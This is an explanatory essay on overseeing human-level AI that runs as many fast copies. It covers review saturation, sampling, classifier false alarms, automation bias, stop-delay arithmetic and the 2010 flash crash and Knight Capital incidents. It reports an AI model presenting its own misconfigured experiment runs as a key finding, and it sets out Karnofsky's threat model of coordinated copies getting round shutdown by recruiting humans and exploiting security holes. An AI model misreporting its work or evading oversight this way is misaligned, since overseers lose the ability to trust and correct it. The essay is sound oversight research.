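# Overseeing human-level AI that runs in many copies and at high speed

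## What human-level AI gains from numbers and speed

Human-level AI does intellectual work about as well as a person does. Unlike a human professional, it is software, so whoever has a working program can run many copies of it, and better hardware makes it run faster. An AI system with the judgement of a decent accountant or programmer may therefore be hard to supervise simply because so many copies work so quickly. Much of the writing on AI risk is instead about systems so far ahead of people that nobody could follow their reasoning well enough to supervise them.

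*Parity-level AI* is AI whose single copies do intellectual work about as well as a competent human professional, and no better. A *copy* is one running session of a model. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. An *agent* is an AI system that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. For example, an agent fixing a bug reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. *Oversight* is the ability of responsible people to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. The definition includes "in time" because a correct judgment about a payment is of little use once the money has gone.

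Oversight can fail because of a *capability gap*, where one AI copy's judgement is so much better than one overseer's that the overseer could not judge its work even with ample time. A history teacher refereeing a paper in algebraic geometry faces a capability gap, and an extra month will not close it. Oversight can also fail because of a *collective gap*, where many copies together have an advantage over the people who oversee them, even when each copy is only as capable as one overseer. A journal editor who receives ten thousand competent papers in a week, all in her own field, faces a collective gap because she cannot judge them all, even though she could judge any one of them.

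A *verifier* is a quick, easy and reliable test of whether an attempt succeeded, such as running a program to see if it crashes or checking a proof. It would help both the teacher and the editor, because they would not have to judge the work themselves. Much intellectual work has no verifier, so somebody has to read it. Even if a collective gap is a form of capability gap, the remedies differ: the teacher needs help to understand the work, while the editor needs more editors or fewer papers.

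### Speed, number and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the three types. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Human-level AI has no advantage in quality but may have an enormous one in speed and numbers.

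Speed is more versatile than numbers. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Numbers help when a task divides into parts that can be done at the same time, and even then the parts have to communicate. Companies and governments, which are collective intelligences of a sort, move slowly compared with the people in them. In July 2026, Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI argued that millions of virtual researchers would help only as far as somebody could divide, coordinate and recombine their work, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

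A million copies will not finish most projects a million times sooner. The gain is much closer to a million-fold when each attempt is independent, as with a million separate emails or a million separate searches for a flaw in a piece of code.

Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, because a fast or numerous intelligence could do the research that leads to a better one. If he is right, AI may not stay at human level for long after reaching it.

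*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) defines a *t*-AGI as an artificial general intelligence that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has time *t* for the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat most experts at recognising objects in a picture or telling whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a start-up or making a scientific discovery. Ngo also defines a (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* people working together on a task for time *t*. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working for a year.

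The definition limits the number of humans and their time, but Ngo deliberately sets aside how many copies the AI runs and for how long. If one copy of a model only matches one expert over a day, ten thousand copies with a sensible division of labour might therefore beat a team of twenty experts over the same day, even though each copy is no cleverer than before.

Ngo also expects the first system that beats experts at tasks of length 100*t* to be far better than any human at tasks of length *t*. On that view, an AI that only matched experts on a month of work would be clearly better than them at jobs of an hour or two.

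A commenter on the essay objected that task length is the wrong thing to measure. Following the plot of a very long novel may be easy for an AI, while designing a new kind of laser sensor, and developing one's own concepts for it along the way, may be very hard, even though each takes a person about a month. Ngo granted that AI will not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, though he expects the times to be closer together than one would guess without his framework. The objection seems good, and it also applies to parity, because "about as well as a competent professional" is an average over tasks at which an AI may perform very unevenly.

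### The argument from headcount

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could threaten civilisation through numbers alone. He imagines a single AI system, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He assumes that developing such a system takes far more computation than running it, and that the developer still has the hardware when training ends and can use it to run copies.

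A forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, which bases its computation estimates on the human brain, estimates that training takes about 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that one copy needs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Since a year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, that is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky gives the number as several hundred million. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

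He treats this as a starting point from which the number of copies could grow to billions. Copies that do valuable work earn money to rent more hardware, and copies that do research find ways to run more copies on existing hardware.

In the last premise, Karnofsky supposes that these copies, for whatever reason, coordinated to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People on Earth would have good reason to worry even if none of the attackers was a genius. He concludes that a coordinated population of that size is a civilisation-level problem even without superior intelligence, and that people should recognise this before asking whether AI would ever want to overthrow humanity.

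The weakest number in the argument is the estimate of how much computation each copy needs. The number of copies falls in proportion as that estimate rises. If a copy needed 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, the same hardware would run about 300,000 copies for a year, which is the workforce of a large company. Karnofsky's answer is the growth loop just described, but it works only if the first few hundred thousand copies can earn and invent well enough to pay for the next million. Even then, the population would take time to grow instead of appearing at once, and the people in charge could use that time.

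Another objection is that copies need not coordinate. A million sessions of one model may do unrelated tasks for a million customers, and rival companies and governments will run rival models, which might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among the owners gives no protection if the AIs have goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together. The important comparison would then be between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. This follows if he is right about the AIs' goals and willingness to cooperate, but their numbers are not evidence for either, and Karnofsky says he is leaving motives for another occasion.

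Oversight can fail even if the copies don't conspire. Without communicating, they can produce more work than anyone can check, and because they share weights, they can make the same mistake at the same time.

People could also switch the servers off. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for a hostile population of AIs but thinks they would find a way round it. They might use persuasion, threats or honest offers to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers in their own names. They might exploit security holes in a company's systems so that they appeared to be working for the company. A modest amount of hardware safe from shutdown could house a large population, and by then the economy might depend so heavily on AI that turning it all off would be painful. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since in civil wars and revolutions people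 go quickly from quiet to open fighting once they see a chance of winning. All this is speculative, as he says, and each of these routes presupposes that the copies are hostile and coordinated.

It is also unclear whether anyone could put several hundred million new workers to use. A trading firm that received a million extra staff tomorrow would need job descriptions, managers and a way to keep them from interfering with one another's work. Most products also need prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and buyers, and having more minds work on the design does not speed these up. AI supervisors might solve the management problem, but they would put another layer of copies between the work and the people responsible for it.

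### How many copies the hardware could run

By October 2026, researchers could estimate the number of AI agents from the supply of chips instead of from a comparison with the brain. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents the AI chips of 2025 through 2027 could run at once. The estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI converts these shipments into an equivalent number of GB300s, an Nvidia chip, and multiplies that by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once.

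For frontier models, Epoch AI estimates 33 to 171 million concurrent agents. The models that cost the most to run set the lower end of that range. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The same hardware would support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. A cheaper model can thus provide 11 to 58 times as many copies as a frontier model would, which may be worthwhile for work where each attempt is independent.

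The frontier range is not far below Karnofsky's several hundred million, and its date is nine years earlier than his. But his figure was what one developer could run on its own training hardware, while Epoch AI's covers all the AI chips that the world's memory supply allows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Some of the chips may have to wait for data centres to be built, and others will be used for training and experiments. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, roughly 7 to 34 million frontier agents would be working for customers. Even the lower figure is about three times the staff of the world's largest private employer, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 million.

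Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the installed chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand appears to be growing much faster than supply. For now, scarce chips therefore limit the number of copies.

An agent in the estimate is one continuously running session, so these figures aren't equivalent to numbers of human workers. A session runs for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour job. By that ratio, 33 to 171 million agents supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and 1.9 billion agents supply those of 8 billion. The conversion compares only hours, not how much work gets done. In an hour, an agent may do what takes a person a day, or it may write an unusable report.

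An earlier Epoch AI estimate shows how much depends on the method used to convert machine time into human work, and how uncertain that conversion still is. Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could field with GPT-5, which it estimated produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through roughly 240,000 tokens, so by that measure GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's daily computation by that of a human brain gives about 100,000. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that the model could do at all.

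### How fast each copy works

A count of copies also leaves out their speed. The two trade off, because a machine that serves more sessions at once generally serves each one more slowly. AA-AgentPerf, a hardware benchmark whose first results Artificial Analysis published in June 2026, accounts for this by replaying the work of real coding agents and counting how many a system can serve while meeting fixed targets for quality of service.

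The best-known figure for speed is a projection by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who knows the systems well but also has an interest in how people see them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a "powerful AI" that could run as millions of instances on the hardware used to train it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it is far beyond human level, but the speed figure doesn't depend on that. A copy would finish a forty-hour week of work in four hours at ten times human speed, or in 24 minutes at a hundred times. A manager who checked every morning would find between six weeks and more than a year of work from each copy that had run continuously since the last check.

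AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of rapid AI progress, gives an estimate of a similar order of magnitude, with about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027 on 6% of a leading company's computing power. These copies, too, are superintelligent. The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second. Epoch AI uses a figure of 380 words a minute for human thought, which would make the same output nearly 80 times human speed. Such multiples are therefore imprecise, even without considering the quality of the words.

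An AI that thinks fast does not always work fast. Amodei notes that the physical world, or the software the AI has to use, may slow it down. OpenAI simulated how long its model GPT-6 Astra takes on the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, and estimated roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A person could still follow work at that pace. The dangerous speed advantages arise in work that an AI can do entirely inside a computer, without waiting for a web page, a laboratory or a reply.

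### Where AI stands in December 2026

No AI system of December 2026 is at parity with people in the strict sense, because each is better at some tasks and worse at others. AI is ahead in parts of mathematics and security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which even GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

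AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standards Epoch AI uses for its employees, and a score of 100% would have meant that it could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. This score doesn't mean that the models are two-thirds of the way to automating the work, since the criteria they met may be the easy ones, and a human who handed in the same work would have been told to redo it.

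In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. An experienced researcher would probably catch the error, but only by checking the setup, which takes much longer than reading the conclusion.

In November Epoch AI ran the test again with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its index of general capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. The test covers the work of one small research organisation, and its pass mark is strict. Still, it comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring whether a manager could accept the work as it stands, which is what matters for parity.

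Hong and her colleagues had already removed chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 can produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. AI seems likely to reach parity with humans one task at a time, while remaining far ahead on some tasks and unusable on others. Each time it reaches parity on a task, the person responsible for that task has a reason to run many copies of the AI on it and to stop checking every result.

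Reasoning about parity is useful, even though no system is exactly there, because holding quality fixed separates causes that real deployments mix together. If a competent person with enough time could judge every piece of the work, any remaining failures must come from the number of copies, their speed or their similarity to one another. More reviewers, slower copies or fewer copies could in principle fix those failures. These measures would not be enough for an AI whose work no overseer can follow.

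Assuming that AI is only at human level may overstate some of the problems of overseeing more capable models, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and may need less checking. But even a low error rate produces many mistakes at high volume. A model that draws charts correctly 95 times in 100 is a good assistant to one analyst, who can throw away the occasional bad chart. A million copies that each draw one chart a day would produce 50,000 bad charts daily, with nothing to distinguish them from the other 950,000.

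## How human review falls behind

*Review saturation* is the state in which work needing review arrives faster than reviewers can examine it with care. Suppose agents produce *A* items a day that need review, and each of *c* reviewers can carefully examine *m* items a day. Together the reviewers clear *cm* items a day. If *A* is larger than *cm*, the backlog grows by *A* − *cm* items every day until somebody slows the agents down, hires more reviewers or lets work through unread. More accurate reviewers fall behind just as fast if they take the same time over each item.

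If a company runs 1,000 agents day and night, and each takes six actions an hour that somebody should check, such as paying an invoice or changing a customer's record, there are 144,000 actions to check a day. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can check 96 in an eight-hour day. The company needs 1,500 reviewers each day, or a staff of 2,100 if each works five days a week. If the agents worked ten times as fast, it would need ten times as many reviewers.

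Both assumed rates are debatable. Five minutes is too long to review a command that lists the files in a folder and far too short to review a new payroll program. But if a company halves the review time and then doubles the number of agents, its reviewers have as much work as before, and doubling the agents is much easier than halving the review time.

Reviewers also need spare capacity. In the standard model of a single reviewer, where items arrive at random and take an average of five minutes to review, an item waits 45 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and more than eight hours if the reviewer is busy 99% of the time. Waits are much shorter with a large team that shares one queue, but even that team falls behind if it has exactly enough people for an average day.

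In practice there may be no visible backlog, because reviewers speed up under pressure. Thirty reviewers could clear all 144,000 actions every day by spending six seconds on each. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through. The report recommends that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer and track the age of the queue, the time spent on each item and how often reviewers overrule the system. When the load passes the maximum, it recommends delaying or pausing agents, or adding reviewers. The report is a conceptual framework and has no new data on how common saturation is.

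### What a sample catches

If the company employs 30 reviewers instead of 1,500, they can carefully examine 2,880 actions a day, or 2% of the total. Suppose they choose these at random and recognise every harmful action they see. If *n* of the day's actions are harmful, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 18% for 10 harmful actions and 87% for 100.

Sampling is a good way to find common faults. If the agents make the same error 100 times a day, the reviewers will almost certainly see it within two days, and the company can then fix the cause and search the records for other cases. But sampling does little to prevent the harm. On an average day the reviewers see two of the 100 errors, perhaps after they have taken effect, and the other 98 go through unreviewed.

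Reviewers who check only a sample of actions will usually miss rare ones, however severe. An agent can do serious harm by deleting a company's main database once, and that deletion has a 98% chance of falling outside the sample. Even if such an act happened once a day, the reviewers would take 50 days on average to see one. To have a 95% chance of seeing a single act, they would have to examine 95% of all actions, which would take 1,425 reviewers, only 5% fewer than examining every action.

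Some harms also can't be seen in any single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer has to know where the contents came from to spot the problem. A 2% sample of individual actions would include both the copying and the sending in only one case out of 2,500. A 2% sample of whole sessions would include both in 2% of cases, but a session takes much longer to read than an action.

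### False alarms

The company could use software to flag suspicious actions for review instead of choosing actions at random. But harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low rate of false alarms would give reviewers a lot of work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a filter of this kind, a *classifier* that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 6.6% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. A slower second stage, which rechecks the actions flagged by the first, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%. The 17% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases.

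If 10 of the 144,000 daily actions were harmful and the same error rates held, the first stage alone would raise about 12,240 false alarms and 9 true ones a day, enough work for 128 reviewers. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every 14 working days. Both stages together would raise 576 false alarms and 8 true ones, which six reviewers could handle. Adding the second stage would therefore save the company 122 salaries, but roughly one more harmful action would get through each day.

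Anthropic mostly avoids this burden by not sending the alarms to people. Instead, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. In an interactive session, a person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

### What the load does to reviewers

In the arithmetic so far, we assumed that reviewers recognise every harmful action they look at, which is far too optimistic. Reviewers can miss harmful actions because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. They can also miss them because of *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention from answering request after request, until they approve by reflex.

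The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

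At a detection rate of 13.6%, the 30 reviewers' chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful actions falls from 87% to 24%. The command was clearly dangerous, so the testers presumably could have judged it correctly if they had read it properly. They missed it through inattention, and would have done so even if the agent had been no smarter than they were.

The experiment has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached a fiftieth request may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and 13.6% is so low that even a large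 correction would leave most of the dangerous commands approved.

Figures from ordinary use also suggest that human review falls behind, but they are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is stronger evidence, although they may reject a plan simply because they wanted something else. Many users stop answering requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

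Fatigue is only part of the explanation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the seven. In another group, a model allowed the harmless actions and referred the rest to the person, which cut the requests to 10, yet people approved 46%. A third group wrote their own rules beforehand, mostly choosing "ask me", and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that their rules required them to review.

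The session took about 11 minutes, too short for participants to get very tired. Some may have liked the idea of travel insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Still, neither a lighter workload nor more reviewers of the same kind would have stopped most of these actions.

Better presentation helps, but it takes time. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four displays. The last column of the table is calculated from the median times and assumes no breaks.

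| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Decisions in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | about 1,770 |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s | about 1,230 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 s | about 750 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s | about 870 |

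The best display more than halved the unsafe approvals but also halved the number of decisions a reviewer could make. With only 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe. Reviewers who see one unsafe request in 70, or one in 1,300, would probably do worse.

### How developers cope

Software developers have supervised agents for longer than most other professions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or connecting to an outside service, without looking closely. Even among developers who carefully reviewed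 most or all of the code, 61% did this. Their code review could miss the harm from these actions, which can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Knowing about past problems did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to check the agents' requests less. These findings are based on self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, and the correlations do not establish causation.

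For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. They put most of their effort into the review, and hardly any of them watched an agent work for long.

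The developers took shortcuts to get through the review. They read the agent's plan and assumed it had been followed, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they often just trusted the agent. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Relying on tests makes sense when the tests are good enough to verify the code, but relying on the plan is riskier because agents depart from their plans.

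The interviews also show that reviewers may have to check the same work more than once, which the simple queue leaves out. When a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may change other parts of the program too, so the developer has to read it all again. If every item comes back once, the reviewers' workload doubles even though the agents have started no new tasks.

These were enthusiastic users at well-funded companies who mostly gave their agents small jobs. Those are easier to review, so people who delegate longer jobs probably have more trouble. Not everybody had given up on careful review, though. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked.

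### Loss of skill

Supervising a machine may also make people worse at supervising it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them less prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An accountant who only approves an agent's accounts will in time find it harder to spot errors in them, and a trainee who starts by approving them may never learn how. After some years, a company may still employ 30 reviewers who can no longer do the job.

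The evidence for this long-term effect is much weaker than the evidence for inattention. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of older kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early findings about people who write essays with AI. Several developers also said in interviews that code was harder to understand when they had not written it, which offers some support. None of these studies measured overseers' skill over a period of years.

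Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every result from a search engine. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent requests authority to act, often partway through a multi-step plan. That difference will make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it.

They also worry about training models on people's approvals. A tired reviewer approves whatever is short, fluent and confident, so this training would favour work that is easy to approve without careful checking, even if the AI has no wish to deceive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that permission systems should not treat it as a settled preference.

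### Letting risk decide what people see

People may not need to check every action, because most of what an agent does is trivial or easy to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse them. The gate blocks dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. If only one action in 100 reaches a person, the company with 1,000 agents needs 15 reviewers instead of 1,500.

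This reply is largely right, and practice is starting to reflect it. Anthropic's coding agent can read files and edit those inside a project without a check, because developers can restore earlier versions. The classifier examines nearly everything else. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In late October 2026, the company began making automated checks the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

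But sorting actions by risk still requires looking at every action. A human sorter would have as many actions to look at as before, so the sorter has to be software, and reviewers will never see any harmful action it labels safe. If the sorter is an AI model, it may also share the faults of the agents it checks.

The sorter must judge what an action will do, and the command alone often doesn't show this. A request to run a program called "setup" looks routine whatever the program contains. The sorter must also judge whether the user has authorised the action. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. The agent must also be unable to persuade the sorter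 to approve an action, so Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads.

A sorter should also flag cases it cannot classify reliably. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where the contents of each file came from and reports "unknown" when the record is incomplete. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When the researchers had it block both violations and unknowns, the share of test cases in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43% to 5%. Yan's classifier, which sorts software tools by what they can do, was less dependable. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it classified five of them inconsistently. Having a person review its low-confidence answers caught some errors, but not those it made with high confidence.

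Good sorting also doesn't guarantee good decisions afterwards. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had let through, so adding a human check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers with fewer cases and more time might do much better, but only if the company leaves them that time instead of giving them more agents to oversee.

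Finally, somebody has to check the sorter, and random sampling is a poor way to do it. At Anthropic's two-stage error rates, between one and two of the company's ten daily harmful actions would pass as safe, among more than 143,000 others. Six of the 30 reviewers would be busy with alarms. If the other 24 examined random actions that had passed, they would find a missed harmful action about once every five weeks, even if they recognised every one they saw. Both Reid and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend planting known errors in the stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. The company could test the sorter this way too. The test would give a result within days, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

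## When actions outrun the power to stop them

Even an overseer who recognises every harmful action on sight needs time to prevent the next one. She has to learn that something is wrong and decide what to do, and then the order to stop has to reach the machines. The agents keep working throughout, so

actions before a halt = action rate × (detection time + decision time + shutdown time).

Suppose 1,000 agents each take two actions a minute, and a company needs 10 minutes to detect a fault, 15 minutes to decide to stop the agents and 35 seconds to stop them. The agents would take about 51,000 actions in that time, fewer than 1,200 of them during the shutdown itself. An instant off switch would therefore prevent only about 2% of the actions, while software that made the decision instantly would prevent 30,000, or about 59%.

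Extra reviewers can help with a high volume of actions by shortening the queue, but they don't solve the problem of speed, because fifteen people cannot make a fifteen-minute decision in one minute. If the agents ran ten times as fast, the same delays would let through more than 500,000 actions.

Some of these actions may be harmless. If only one agent has gone wrong, it takes about 51 actions before the halt, and a person can check those by hand. All 51,000 actions are suspect only if all the agents may share the fault.

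Automated trading provides the clearest evidence of the harm speed alone can cause. The programs followed simple rules and had no general intelligence, so their being more capable than their overseers cannot explain what went wrong.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly reconstructed the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Their findings appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which traders use to bet on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly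 the sale went through, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

For about nine minutes, other buyers absorbed the selling. Many were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Then these traders began to sell too, and between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3%. Trading volume rose, and the program responded by selling more, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). But high volume did not mean there were many willing buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders passed about 27,000 contracts back and forth among themselves in some 15 seconds.

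At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, said the sale of just 1,100 contracts caused this drop. The exchange's software then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

The investor's program kept selling as the market rose, until 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and about 40,000 more in the last six minutes. Somebody at the investor's firm could have stopped it during the first 13 minutes, but no person could have reacted within the final half-second before the pause.

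### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of mistaken orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one of them. That server still held an old routine, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

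Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so the firm missed the warning.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because that account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits it was supposed to help them watch, and lagged when trading was heavy.

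The technology team then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old routine on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped, at about 10:15, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's staff noticed the symptom early, then spent most of the 45 minutes working out what it meant. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The exposure formula assumes a constant action rate, but their repair shows that a hurried intervention can raise it.

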